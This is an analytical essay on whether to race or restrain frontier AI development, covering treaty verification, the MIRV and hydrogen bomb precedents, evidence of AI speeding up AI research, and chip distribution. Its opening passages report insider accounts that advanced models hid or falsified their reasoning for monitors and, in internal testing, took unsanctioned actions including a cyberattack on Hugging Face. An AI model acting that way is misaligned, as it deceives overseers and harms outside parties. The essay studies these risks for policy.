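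Such corrections depend on somebody noticing the problem in time. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to control in tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models, so it is hard to tell how common these views are. Some of the insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

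A slow public release also does nothing about accidents that happen before release. Fortune (2026) reported in September that models Anthropic and OpenAI were still testing internally had taken unsanctioned actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Society can recover from incidents of that size and learn from them. Gradual deployment is a good way to handle mistakes that people can see and survive, but people may be unable to see or survive the mistakes that worry Scher and colleagues.

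### Verification while data centers are large

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and data centers that hold so many are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that relies on this. Its members, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site.

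Scher and colleagues give several reasons for not waiting. Every year adds chips whose location no inspector knows. Registering new chips would not solve this, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if their share of the total shrinks. Large secret government facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but governments may build them once they see what superintelligence would mean for their power. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has also been falling about threefold a year, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters.

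The most important change would come when somebody trained a dangerous model. Until then, inspectors only have to prevent certain training runs. Afterwards, they also have to control who runs the model and for what, which requires more invasive checks. If the developer had published the weights, inspectors could not realistically find every copy. A model that could automate AI research could also offset any limits on chips by finding more efficient methods.

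Racing is not the only cause of these changes. Companies would make more chips for ordinary commercial use even if nobody were racing, and methods would keep improving under a slowdown that limited only computing power. To slow that improvement, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sets out ways to check compliance. Developers would keep records of their training data for review and submit their training code to inspectors, who would look for new methods.

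Time can also make verification easier. Engineers are still developing ways to confirm what a chip is doing, and Carlsmith expects AI to help with monitoring. A later treaty might therefore have better verification tools but far more to inspect. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI that could end the world. He is much less sure about decades, mainly because a government could secretly improve its algorithms on uncounted chips. On his view, a shorter halt can still be verified, but the very long one that Scher and colleagues want may never have been verifiable.

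### What racing teaches rivals about each other

In Carlsmith's example of two countries, with the values added earlier, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 46 percent likely to hold back too. Each country sees what the other is doing, so when one races, the other becomes less confident that its rival will hold back.

Suppose a government is 60 percent confident that its rival is willing to hold back. A willing rival might still expand its program out of fear, say half the time, while an unwilling one certainly would. If the government sees the rival expand, its confidence should fall to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 43 percent. That is below the threshold, so the government races, and the rival draws the same conclusion about it, even though both may have been willing to hold back.

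Suspicion of this kind is easier to reverse than the spread of chips. In the same example, any evidence twice as likely to come from a willing rival as from an unwilling one would restore the original 60 percent. But the most convincing evidence comes from verification. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so voluntary declarations would reassure neither. Carlsmith adds that if neither country can check the other's research on algorithms, each may expect the other to continue that research in secret and so continue its own, even if both have kept their promises about chips.

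### Investors, agencies and armed forces

A race also creates people and institutions with a stake in continuing it. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Anthropic has since gone public. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

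Armed forces add to the pressure to race. Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic had refused a request on safety grounds, the US Defense Department cut its use of the company's Claude models and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The department wanted the technology but evidently did not depend on any one supplier, so a company that refused could expect a competitor to replace it.

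A race can still be stopped. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Voters are also pushing against a race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that concern about electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections. But people who object to data centers because of their electricity bills may lose interest once somebody else pays for the power, while shareholders will still want growth.

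The companies may also appear to show restraint by withholding models from the public while they continue to develop and use more powerful AI. According to Mills, their staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The public and rival governments would then learn less about the companies' AI. Anthropic itself commented that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

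### A regime of restraint that outlasts its purpose

Restraint may lose a government its lead, and it may also create institutions that nobody can later remove. If the government could recover everything it lost through restraint, even modest losses from racing would favor restraint.

Carlsmith considers this second danger one of the strongest objections to international restraint. Within a country, a regulator can approve or forbid new AI systems without building any, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft it does not make. No equally neutral body exists between countries. To approve an American company's next model, international inspectors would need to see the company's most valuable secrets, and the United States would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass them on. The rivals could instead share everything in a single joint project, or one country could become powerful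 enough to impose limits on the rest, but either would concentrate control over AI in very few hands. Ruling out secret research everywhere would also require surveillance that Carlsmith finds much more frightening than tracking chips.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty, but they think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company builds superintelligence and manages to control it, between one and ten people might end up with unrivaled power and little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to set up better institutions first. The treaty would protect against abuse by giving inspectors narrow powers, sharing control among countries and requiring transparency.

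Their answer is stronger for the halt itself than for what comes after it. One condition they suggest for lifting the restrictions is the creation of a globally monitored AI development project, which would raise Carlsmith's worry again. Until then, an executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want changes to require the agreement of only a few parties so that the treaty stays flexible, but this means two governments could decide how long everyone else's restrictions last.

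Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, which would end the regime on a fixed date unless its members renewed it. But making restraint easier to end also makes it easier to break. If countries keep their chips in monitored data centers, as Scher and colleagues propose, they can resume work soon after the danger has passed, but a country that walks out can resume just as fast. If they dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, every country, including a defector, might need a decade or more to rebuild.

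Whether racing permanently closes off more options than restraint therefore depends on the form restraint takes. A temporary cap on computing power overseen by several independent bodies is probably easier to undo than the spread of millions of untracked chips. A regime that one country enforces through military dominance might be as permanent as anything a race could produce.

### Whether anyone would have used the safe route

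Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They wrote that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In September 2026, Trump and Xi rejected calls for a slowdown, which suggests that this has not changed.

A route has no option value if nobody would ever take it. In the base example, holding beats racing only if the government has at least a 16 percent chance of getting an answer in time, assuming it would act on that answer. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting one in time, it must also be at least 32 percent likely to act on it for holding to beat racing.

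The argument depends on the political will that governments may have later, which Carlsmith thinks could change dramatically as AI begins to transform people's lives. He cites the Second World War, when the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people against a threat they took seriously. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which need less support, and adding the remaining measures as governments become more worried.

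Governments will probably become more worried when they see more powerful AI, but building it also makes a treaty harder to verify. The argument against racing is strongest if governments would become willing to agree to a treaty only shortly after it could no longer be verified. Something like this happened with nuclear missiles around 1970.

### Multiple-warhead missiles, 1968–1975

Early long-range missiles carried one nuclear warhead each. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several and can send each to a different target. The United States developed MIRVs partly to overwhelm the missile defenses the Soviet Union was building, and first tested them on 16 August 1968. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, used American archives to reconstruct how the two countries then failed to ban them.

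The United States and the Soviet Union could each see the other's flight tests, but neither could count the warheads inside a missile in its silo without an on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union refused to allow. In *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs described the resulting "point of no return". Once either side had tested multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) enough to trust them, the other would have to assume that it was deploying them and respond. In October 1969 the subcommittee found no firm evidence that either side had reached that point, but warned that the chance of a ban was "fast slipping away". The United States had planned to finish its tests by June 1970.

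Verification was imperfect even before then. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Wheeler objected that a moratorium would rest on trust in an unpredictable adversary that might test in ways American intelligence would miss. The subcommittee had heard that a missile could release only one of its warheads during a test, or that radar-reflecting chaff could hide what the missile was doing. Its members therefore wanted additional rules on how both countries launched missiles. But Kissinger's scientific advisers and an official advisory committee both thought that the United States could safely monitor a ban without on-site inspections.

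President Lyndon Johnson might have proposed a ban on MIRVs in the autumn of 1968, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia prevented the talks from starting. His successor, Richard Nixon, wanted MIRVs. In April 1970, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, approved an offer to ban them that required on-site inspections, so that the Soviet Union would refuse. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment, which would have let it keep testing. The United States completed its tests that summer, after which a ban on flight tests would have stopped only the Soviet Union.

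Kissinger later wrote in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time, that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. This is a weak excuse, because records cited by Kieninger show that Nixon had forbidden his negotiators even to explore Soviet views on one. Still, nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a serious offer.

The United States gained a few years of superiority in warheads at a fairly low cost. The arms agreement of 1972 allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, but Kissinger's deputy estimated that American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and Soviet missiles 3,700. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in the summer of 1973, five years after the first American test, and deployed them in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Those missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more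 warheads, so in the long run MIRVs threatened to make American land-based missiles more vulnerable.

By 1973 Kissinger wanted limits on MIRVs. He warned privately that unrestricted Soviet MIRVs would create "a first strike world again", in which each side would be tempted to attack first in a crisis. In May he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev refused. In November 1974 the most he could get was a tentative ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs on each side. He told reporters afterwards, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world".

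The arms control analyst Michael Krepon doubts that regret. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), he argues that Nixon and Kissinger knew the consequences and accepted them because they wanted freedom of action. Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and the White House believed the United States would fall behind without MIRVs. Kissinger's associate William Hyland called the refusal to ban them a "truly fateful decision", but doubted that anyone could have won over both the Pentagon and the Soviet Union.

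The case strongly supports the claim that a race can close a route to safety, and that the leader may want it back within a few years. According to Krepon, about fifteen years passed before an American president and a Soviet leader were willing to trade such weapons away. The case gives much less support to the claim that governments would use a safe route if they had one, because this one was open for nearly two years and the side in the lead chose not to take it.

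The comparison with AI has limits, and they do not all favor the same side. Satellites or radar can detect a flight test, but a data center may look the same from outside whatever its owner is training, so the window for AI may close without anyone noticing. Two governments controlled all the missiles that mattered, whereas AI also involves private companies, and many of their customers would lose something in a pause. MIRVs made war more tempting to the governments that controlled them, but Scher and colleagues fear an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes.

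MIRVs did not help the United States build the next generation of missiles faster, and the Soviet Union caught up. If AI can speed up its own development, a country that falls five years behind may not be able to catch up.

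## The argument that restraint cannot be undone

Advocates of racing expect a country that falls behind in AI to stay behind. Restraint is irreversible in the way they fear only if the country leads now, would lose its lead by slowing down, could not regain it, and would suffer gravely from the loss. If the country can regain its lead, losing it is only a setback, though perhaps a damaging one.

### Who makes the argument

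Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and compress many years of progress into one. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He also wanted the lead to be large enough for the United States to use some of it for safety.

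People who run AI companies have made similar arguments. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model, Amodei called for export controls to stop China from taking a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything" (404 Media, *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*). Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was not to squander their advantage. In September 2026, Trump posted repeatedly about winning the AI race, and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

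The plan in that title was Amodei's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI companies must slow down, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore agrees that losing the lead would be grave but denies that slowing down would necessarily mean losing it. Under his plan, companies in democracies would slow down together, export controls would stay in place, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf reported that Altman and Musk responded favorably, but he objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and should not be trusted to set its speed.

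### Which lead a pause would lose

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country can lead on some capabilities and not on others, by a little or a lot, and for a month or a decade. Bauschard asks how having a slightly better top model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also matter.

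Anthropic's policy paper says the democracies' large lead is in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier in model quality. A pause in training would affect these two leads differently. A country that stops training larger models keeps its chips, and can go on making more if the pause allows it, but its lead in models starts to shrink at once if the rival keeps working.

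Carlsmith gives a way to estimate how fast a leader's advantage shrinks. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the leader makes no further progress, a follower with a tenth of its computing power can make up the difference with better algorithms. The table extends his calculation to the whole range.

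| Computing power needed halves every | Follower with 10% of the leader's | Follower with 1% of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

In practice the follower would probably take longer, because testing new algorithms also takes computing power and there would be fewer published ideas to copy. AI that speeds up research could shorten the time again. A follower that catches up has matched only the model the leader had when it paused. When the leader resumes, it still has ten times the computing power, and if it can find or copy the follower's methods, it can quickly move ahead again. A leader that pauses unilaterally for several years could well lose its lead in models, but the pause alone would not make that loss permanent.

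The leading country can keep its lead in a joint pause if everyone stops, but Carlsmith thinks democracies may well lose some or all of their lead under real agreements, for example if they regulate their own companies and authoritarian countries don't.

### How months could become permanent

The usual explanation for why a lost lead would be permanent is recursive self-improvement, which is supposed to let the first laboratory to start it keep extending its lead.

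Accelerating progress does not by itself lengthen a leader's lead in time. If two laboratories follow exactly the same path six months apart, the follower reaches each point six months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. But the gap in capability grows as progress speeds up. If capability on some scale doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. If progress eventually levels off, the follower catches up six months later.

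The gap becomes permanent only if the leader uses its temporary superiority to stop the follower, for example by sabotaging its data centers or taking control of resources that both need, or if the follower's path is slower than the leader's, because it has fewer chips or because growth speeds up with size. Either is possible, but a forecast that AI will soon improve itself doesn't establish either.

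### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The forecast looks much better supported than it did a year ago. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast on well-defined tasks since October 2025 as it did over the preceding year and a half. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

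The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR's staff had apparently not expected so much, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised only by their reaction.

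Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the observed progress had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had met the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that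 the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Cotra's arithmetic also shows what holds self-improvement back. AI capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms, so doubling overall progress takes an algorithmic speedup of perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

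√(research labor × computing power for experiments).

With the same chips, improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally put the figure at about twelve. By the same formula, another tenfold increase in labor would speed up algorithmic progress only about threefold unless the chips increased too. Chips therefore limit how fast a leader can extend its lead, but a follower with a quarter of the chips for experiments would need four times the labor to keep up.

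Work other than coding can also limit a researcher's output. In the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, one participant calculated that if such work takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace it, even instant coding at most doubles the researcher's output. But AI systems are taking over more of that work too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026 that there was a better than 60 percent chance of an AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028.

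OpenAI's data show an even sharper acceleration, though in a narrower measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before the model goes through any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

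The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the slow period understates OpenAI's normal pace, and the factor of seven exaggerates the change. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the reinforcement learning after pretraining, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

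All this evidence is about the speed of progress, not the gap between rivals. Amodei thinks self-improvement is starting across the industry, and if everyone speeds up equally, nobody's lead gets longer.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The researcher Tom Davidson examined the route to a permanent lead that needs no sabotage or war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he asked whether the leading country could simply grow until everyone else hardly mattered. When countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output, and growth itself may accelerate. Davidson models this with the equation

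*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. A larger *Y*₀ means faster growth.

Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40, and that they neither trade with nor copy each other. By the time the larger bloc has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has not quite tripled, and the larger has 98 percent of world output. The equation can't hold forever, because it eventually makes output infinite, but it shows how a moderate lead in size could become overwhelming. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

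Trade weakens the result. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country can make everything it needs, so breaking off trade might cut output to a third for a while. Davidson thinks a leader might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster.

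Davidson is less sure about diffusion, the spread of technology to followers, who can copy what the leader had to discover. He thinks the mere announcement of OpenAI's o1 model made similar systems much easier to build. American companies would also compete to sell AI services to foreign factories, which would then build the new robots. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks such an effort is most likely to come from a group of allies that extends today's chip controls.

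A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubts that blocking diffusion would be so hard. The participant argues that once AI systems do the research, few or no humans will know the important secrets, so there will be nobody to bribe or recruit as a spy. A head start of years would then definitely be enough, and one of months might be. But this requires the leader to keep its AI systems from leaking secrets, which is a problem of controlling AI, and it assumes that no other country attacks the leader or cuts off its trade in the meantime.

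A lost lead could therefore become permanent, but only if a rival overtook the leader, then turned its advantage into size or force, and then stopped its methods from spreading. If each step has a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the chance of all three is about 34 percent.

### The same process makes racing harder to undo

If AI advances fast enough for a leader to pull away in months, a mistake can grow just as quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such rapid change would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. A company that finds a flaw in its training method after three months may already have used the flawed model to design its successor. The company can still stop easily, but it may be hard to return to a state in which people understand what they have built.

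Amodei himself gives the acceleration that makes a lead so valuable as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Bauschard sees a contradiction in wanting an overwhelming lead in a technology that might escape control. He asks why anyone would assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else that makes a country strong.

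In the example from earlier sections, a pause with a 54 percent chance of permanently losing the lead is a bad choice when the hazard is 0.3. An adviser who puts the chance that high because of rapid self-improvement should probably raise the hazard too. At a hazard of 0.6, the government should hold, whether or not the rival is safe.

How bad it would be to lose the race also depends on whether superintelligence can be controlled. An authoritarian government can use it to entrench itself only if it can make the system obey. Carlsmith thinks some advocates of restraint rely too heavily on this point. He doubts that they can safely ignore permanent authoritarianism on the grounds that nobody will control superintelligence or that extinction would be much worse.

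### Pauses that harden into bans

Another worry is that a pause meant to last a year could become permanent. Officials may keep extending it because they would be blamed for a disaster if they approved a dangerous system, but not for medicines that were never developed because of the pause. Advocates of the pause may also set a standard for resuming that no developer can meet.

In the base example, never racing is worth 0 and holding with full information is worth 63. If a pause has a chance *z* of never ending, holding is worth 63(1 − *z*), which beats the 10 from racing now unless *z* exceeds 84 percent. But at a hazard of 0.1, racing now becomes the better choice once *z* exceeds only about 14 percent. People who think AI is fairly safe therefore have good reason to care how a pause would end, while those who think it is very dangerous can tolerate a clumsy procedure for ending it.

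At least one scientific pause has ended quickly. In 1974, leading biologists called for a moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments, and early the next year a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. But those biologists were setting rules for themselves and wanted to get back to work, and a treaty between suspicious governments has no such group in charge. Carlsmith prefers stage-by-stage approval, which would avoid a single pause that ends only once someone declares the problem solved. He would also let officials adjust the standards if unapproved projects start to catch up.

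Critics sometimes claim both that a pause would collapse because rivals would cheat and that it would last forever. Each outcome makes the other less likely, since a rival that cheats gives everyone else a reason to resume. But both could happen at once in different countries. A democracy might keep its ban because its voters and courts enforce it, while a rival breaks the agreement in secret. The democracy would then lose both its lead and the benefits of AI. This possibility is a stronger objection to a pause than either claim alone.

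### The overhang

If algorithms and chips keep improving during a pause, developers can make a large jump when it ends. Carlsmith worries that this jump could harm a society that has not adapted to it.

If the computing power that algorithms need halved every 8 months during a two-year pause, developers could do eight times as much with the same chips when it ended. If the stock of chips also doubled each year, their first training run after the pause could be effectively 32 times as large as their last one before it. According to gw, something similar happened by accident at OpenAI, where two years of delayed progress arrived within months.

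After the jump, AI is no more advanced than it would have been by the same date without a pause. But the pause removes the intermediate models that researchers and the public might have learned from. A pause is a bad choice if those models would have taught them more than the extra two years of research did, though it can be a good one if the models were themselves dangerous.

Governments could also limit how quickly developers use the backlog that built up during the pause. Suppose they allowed effective training compute to double every two months after the pause, when it would normally double about every five months in these conditions. Developers would then use up the backlog in about 17 months, with time to test each stage. A pause that also limited chip production or research on algorithms would leave a smaller backlog.

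The overhang is more dangerous when rivals distrust each other. The longer a pause lasts, the more a country gains by being first to break it, because it can make two years of progress in a single training run. The largest runs last three to four months, according to outside estimates cited by gw. If detection took five months, the other side would find out after the run had finished. A long pause therefore needs faster detection than a short one, or a limit on the chips and ideas that accumulate.

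### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

The United States faced an earlier version of this argument after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some scientists and politicians, including the physicist Edward Teller, wanted the fastest possible program to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. They argued that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, so holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

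The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) reconstructs the dispute from the committee's then newly declassified report. The eight members present opposed such an effort, although they gave a determined program a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of them wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the bomb. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi loosely tied their commitment to an invitation to other countries to make the same pledge, and thought existing methods would probably detect a violator's test. All eight recommended more and better fission bombs, and the majority argued that the existing stock could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

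The committee also faced the problem of dependent learning, because it saw "no experimental approach short of actual test" that would show whether a design worked.

President Harry Truman rejected the advice early in 1950. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design the following year, and the United States exploded its first large hydrogen device, Mike, on November 1, 1952.

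Some of those who wanted to wait tried once more in 1952, when Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, and a State Department panel under Oppenheimer proposed postponing that test. They hoped the two countries might agree not to test such weapons, a promise each could check from afar. The government went ahead, and Bush later testified that the test had ended the chance of the only agreement he thought possible. McGeorge Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, wrote in The New York Review of Books that a great opportunity for arms control might have been missed. He pointed out that neither government had ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

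York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what the United States would have lost through restraint if the Soviet Union had ignored it. He assumed that the United States would have improved its fission bombs and started a crash program once it detected the Soviet test of August 1953, which was partly thermonuclear but much smaller than the American Mike test. He considered two scenarios, one in which the Soviet Union still developed a true hydrogen bomb as fast as it did and one in which it took longer without the American example.

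| | First American hydrogen bomb test | First Soviet hydrogen bomb test | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | United States, by three years |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | United States, by about one to three years |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | Anywhere from United States by two months to Soviet Union by five |

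York concluded that the nuclear balance would have held even in the worst case. Going from a first test to a large stockpile usually took several years, and the United States had more factories. It also had a 500-kiloton fission bomb, tested in the same month as Mike, for the few targets that needed one. In his 1976 book *The Advisors*, York argued more generally that American policy had driven the arms race "at a substantially faster pace than was really necessary" for the country's security, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011).

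York's most probable case assumes that Mike helped the Soviet Union by proving that a better design existed and perhaps by leaving clues in its fallout. Soviet weapon designers later denied that they had learned anything useful from the fallout, which makes a long Soviet delay less certain. Andrei Sakharov, one of those designers, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and exploited it. His account counts heavily against the hopes of Fermi, Rabi and Bundy, but less against York's argument, because York had assumed that the Soviet Union would continue its work.

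A harder question for York is whether the United States would have caught up as quickly as he supposed. Teller and Ulam had their idea while working on a test that the crash program had produced, and Teller thought nobody could have gone on confidently without that test. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, Bethe (1989) compared the surprise of their idea to that of nuclear fission. If the decisive step was so unpredictable, either country might have found it years earlier or later than York supposed. His guess of about three years is reasonable, given better computers and the continuing work on smaller thermonuclear reactions, which the committee had supported, but events could have gone worse than his worst case.

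Advocates of the crash program were right that the Soviet Union would build the hydrogen bomb, but a Soviet lead would probably have been short and of little military use. Hydrogen bombs, like MIRVs, did not speed up the design of their successors, and it took years to turn a successful test into an arsenal. AI may differ in both respects, because a laboratory that finishes training a model can run thousands of copies at once and put them to work on its successor. A country five months behind would then have to rely on the weapons it already had, and on the leader's AI being unable to defeat them.

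## Computing power: how fast an advantage can be lost or rebuilt

A country that resumes AI development after a pause starts with whatever chips, buildings and electricity it has at that point. How much it has lost depends on what it stopped. If a government halts large training runs but leaves every chip in place, it can reverse the halt within weeks. A halt to data center construction takes much longer to reverse. A government can also give up part of its lead without pausing anything, by letting a rival buy its best chips.

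### Who has the chips

The research institute Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips made in China. The gap is widening, and the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

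China's share also depends on what is counted. It has about 18 percent of AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Smuggling makes all these figures uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

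American developers also concentrate more computing power in one place. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) compares the largest known American and Chinese training runs of 2025. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as many arithmetic operations as training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

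### What China can make for itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million much more powerful chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped chips for Google equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the year.

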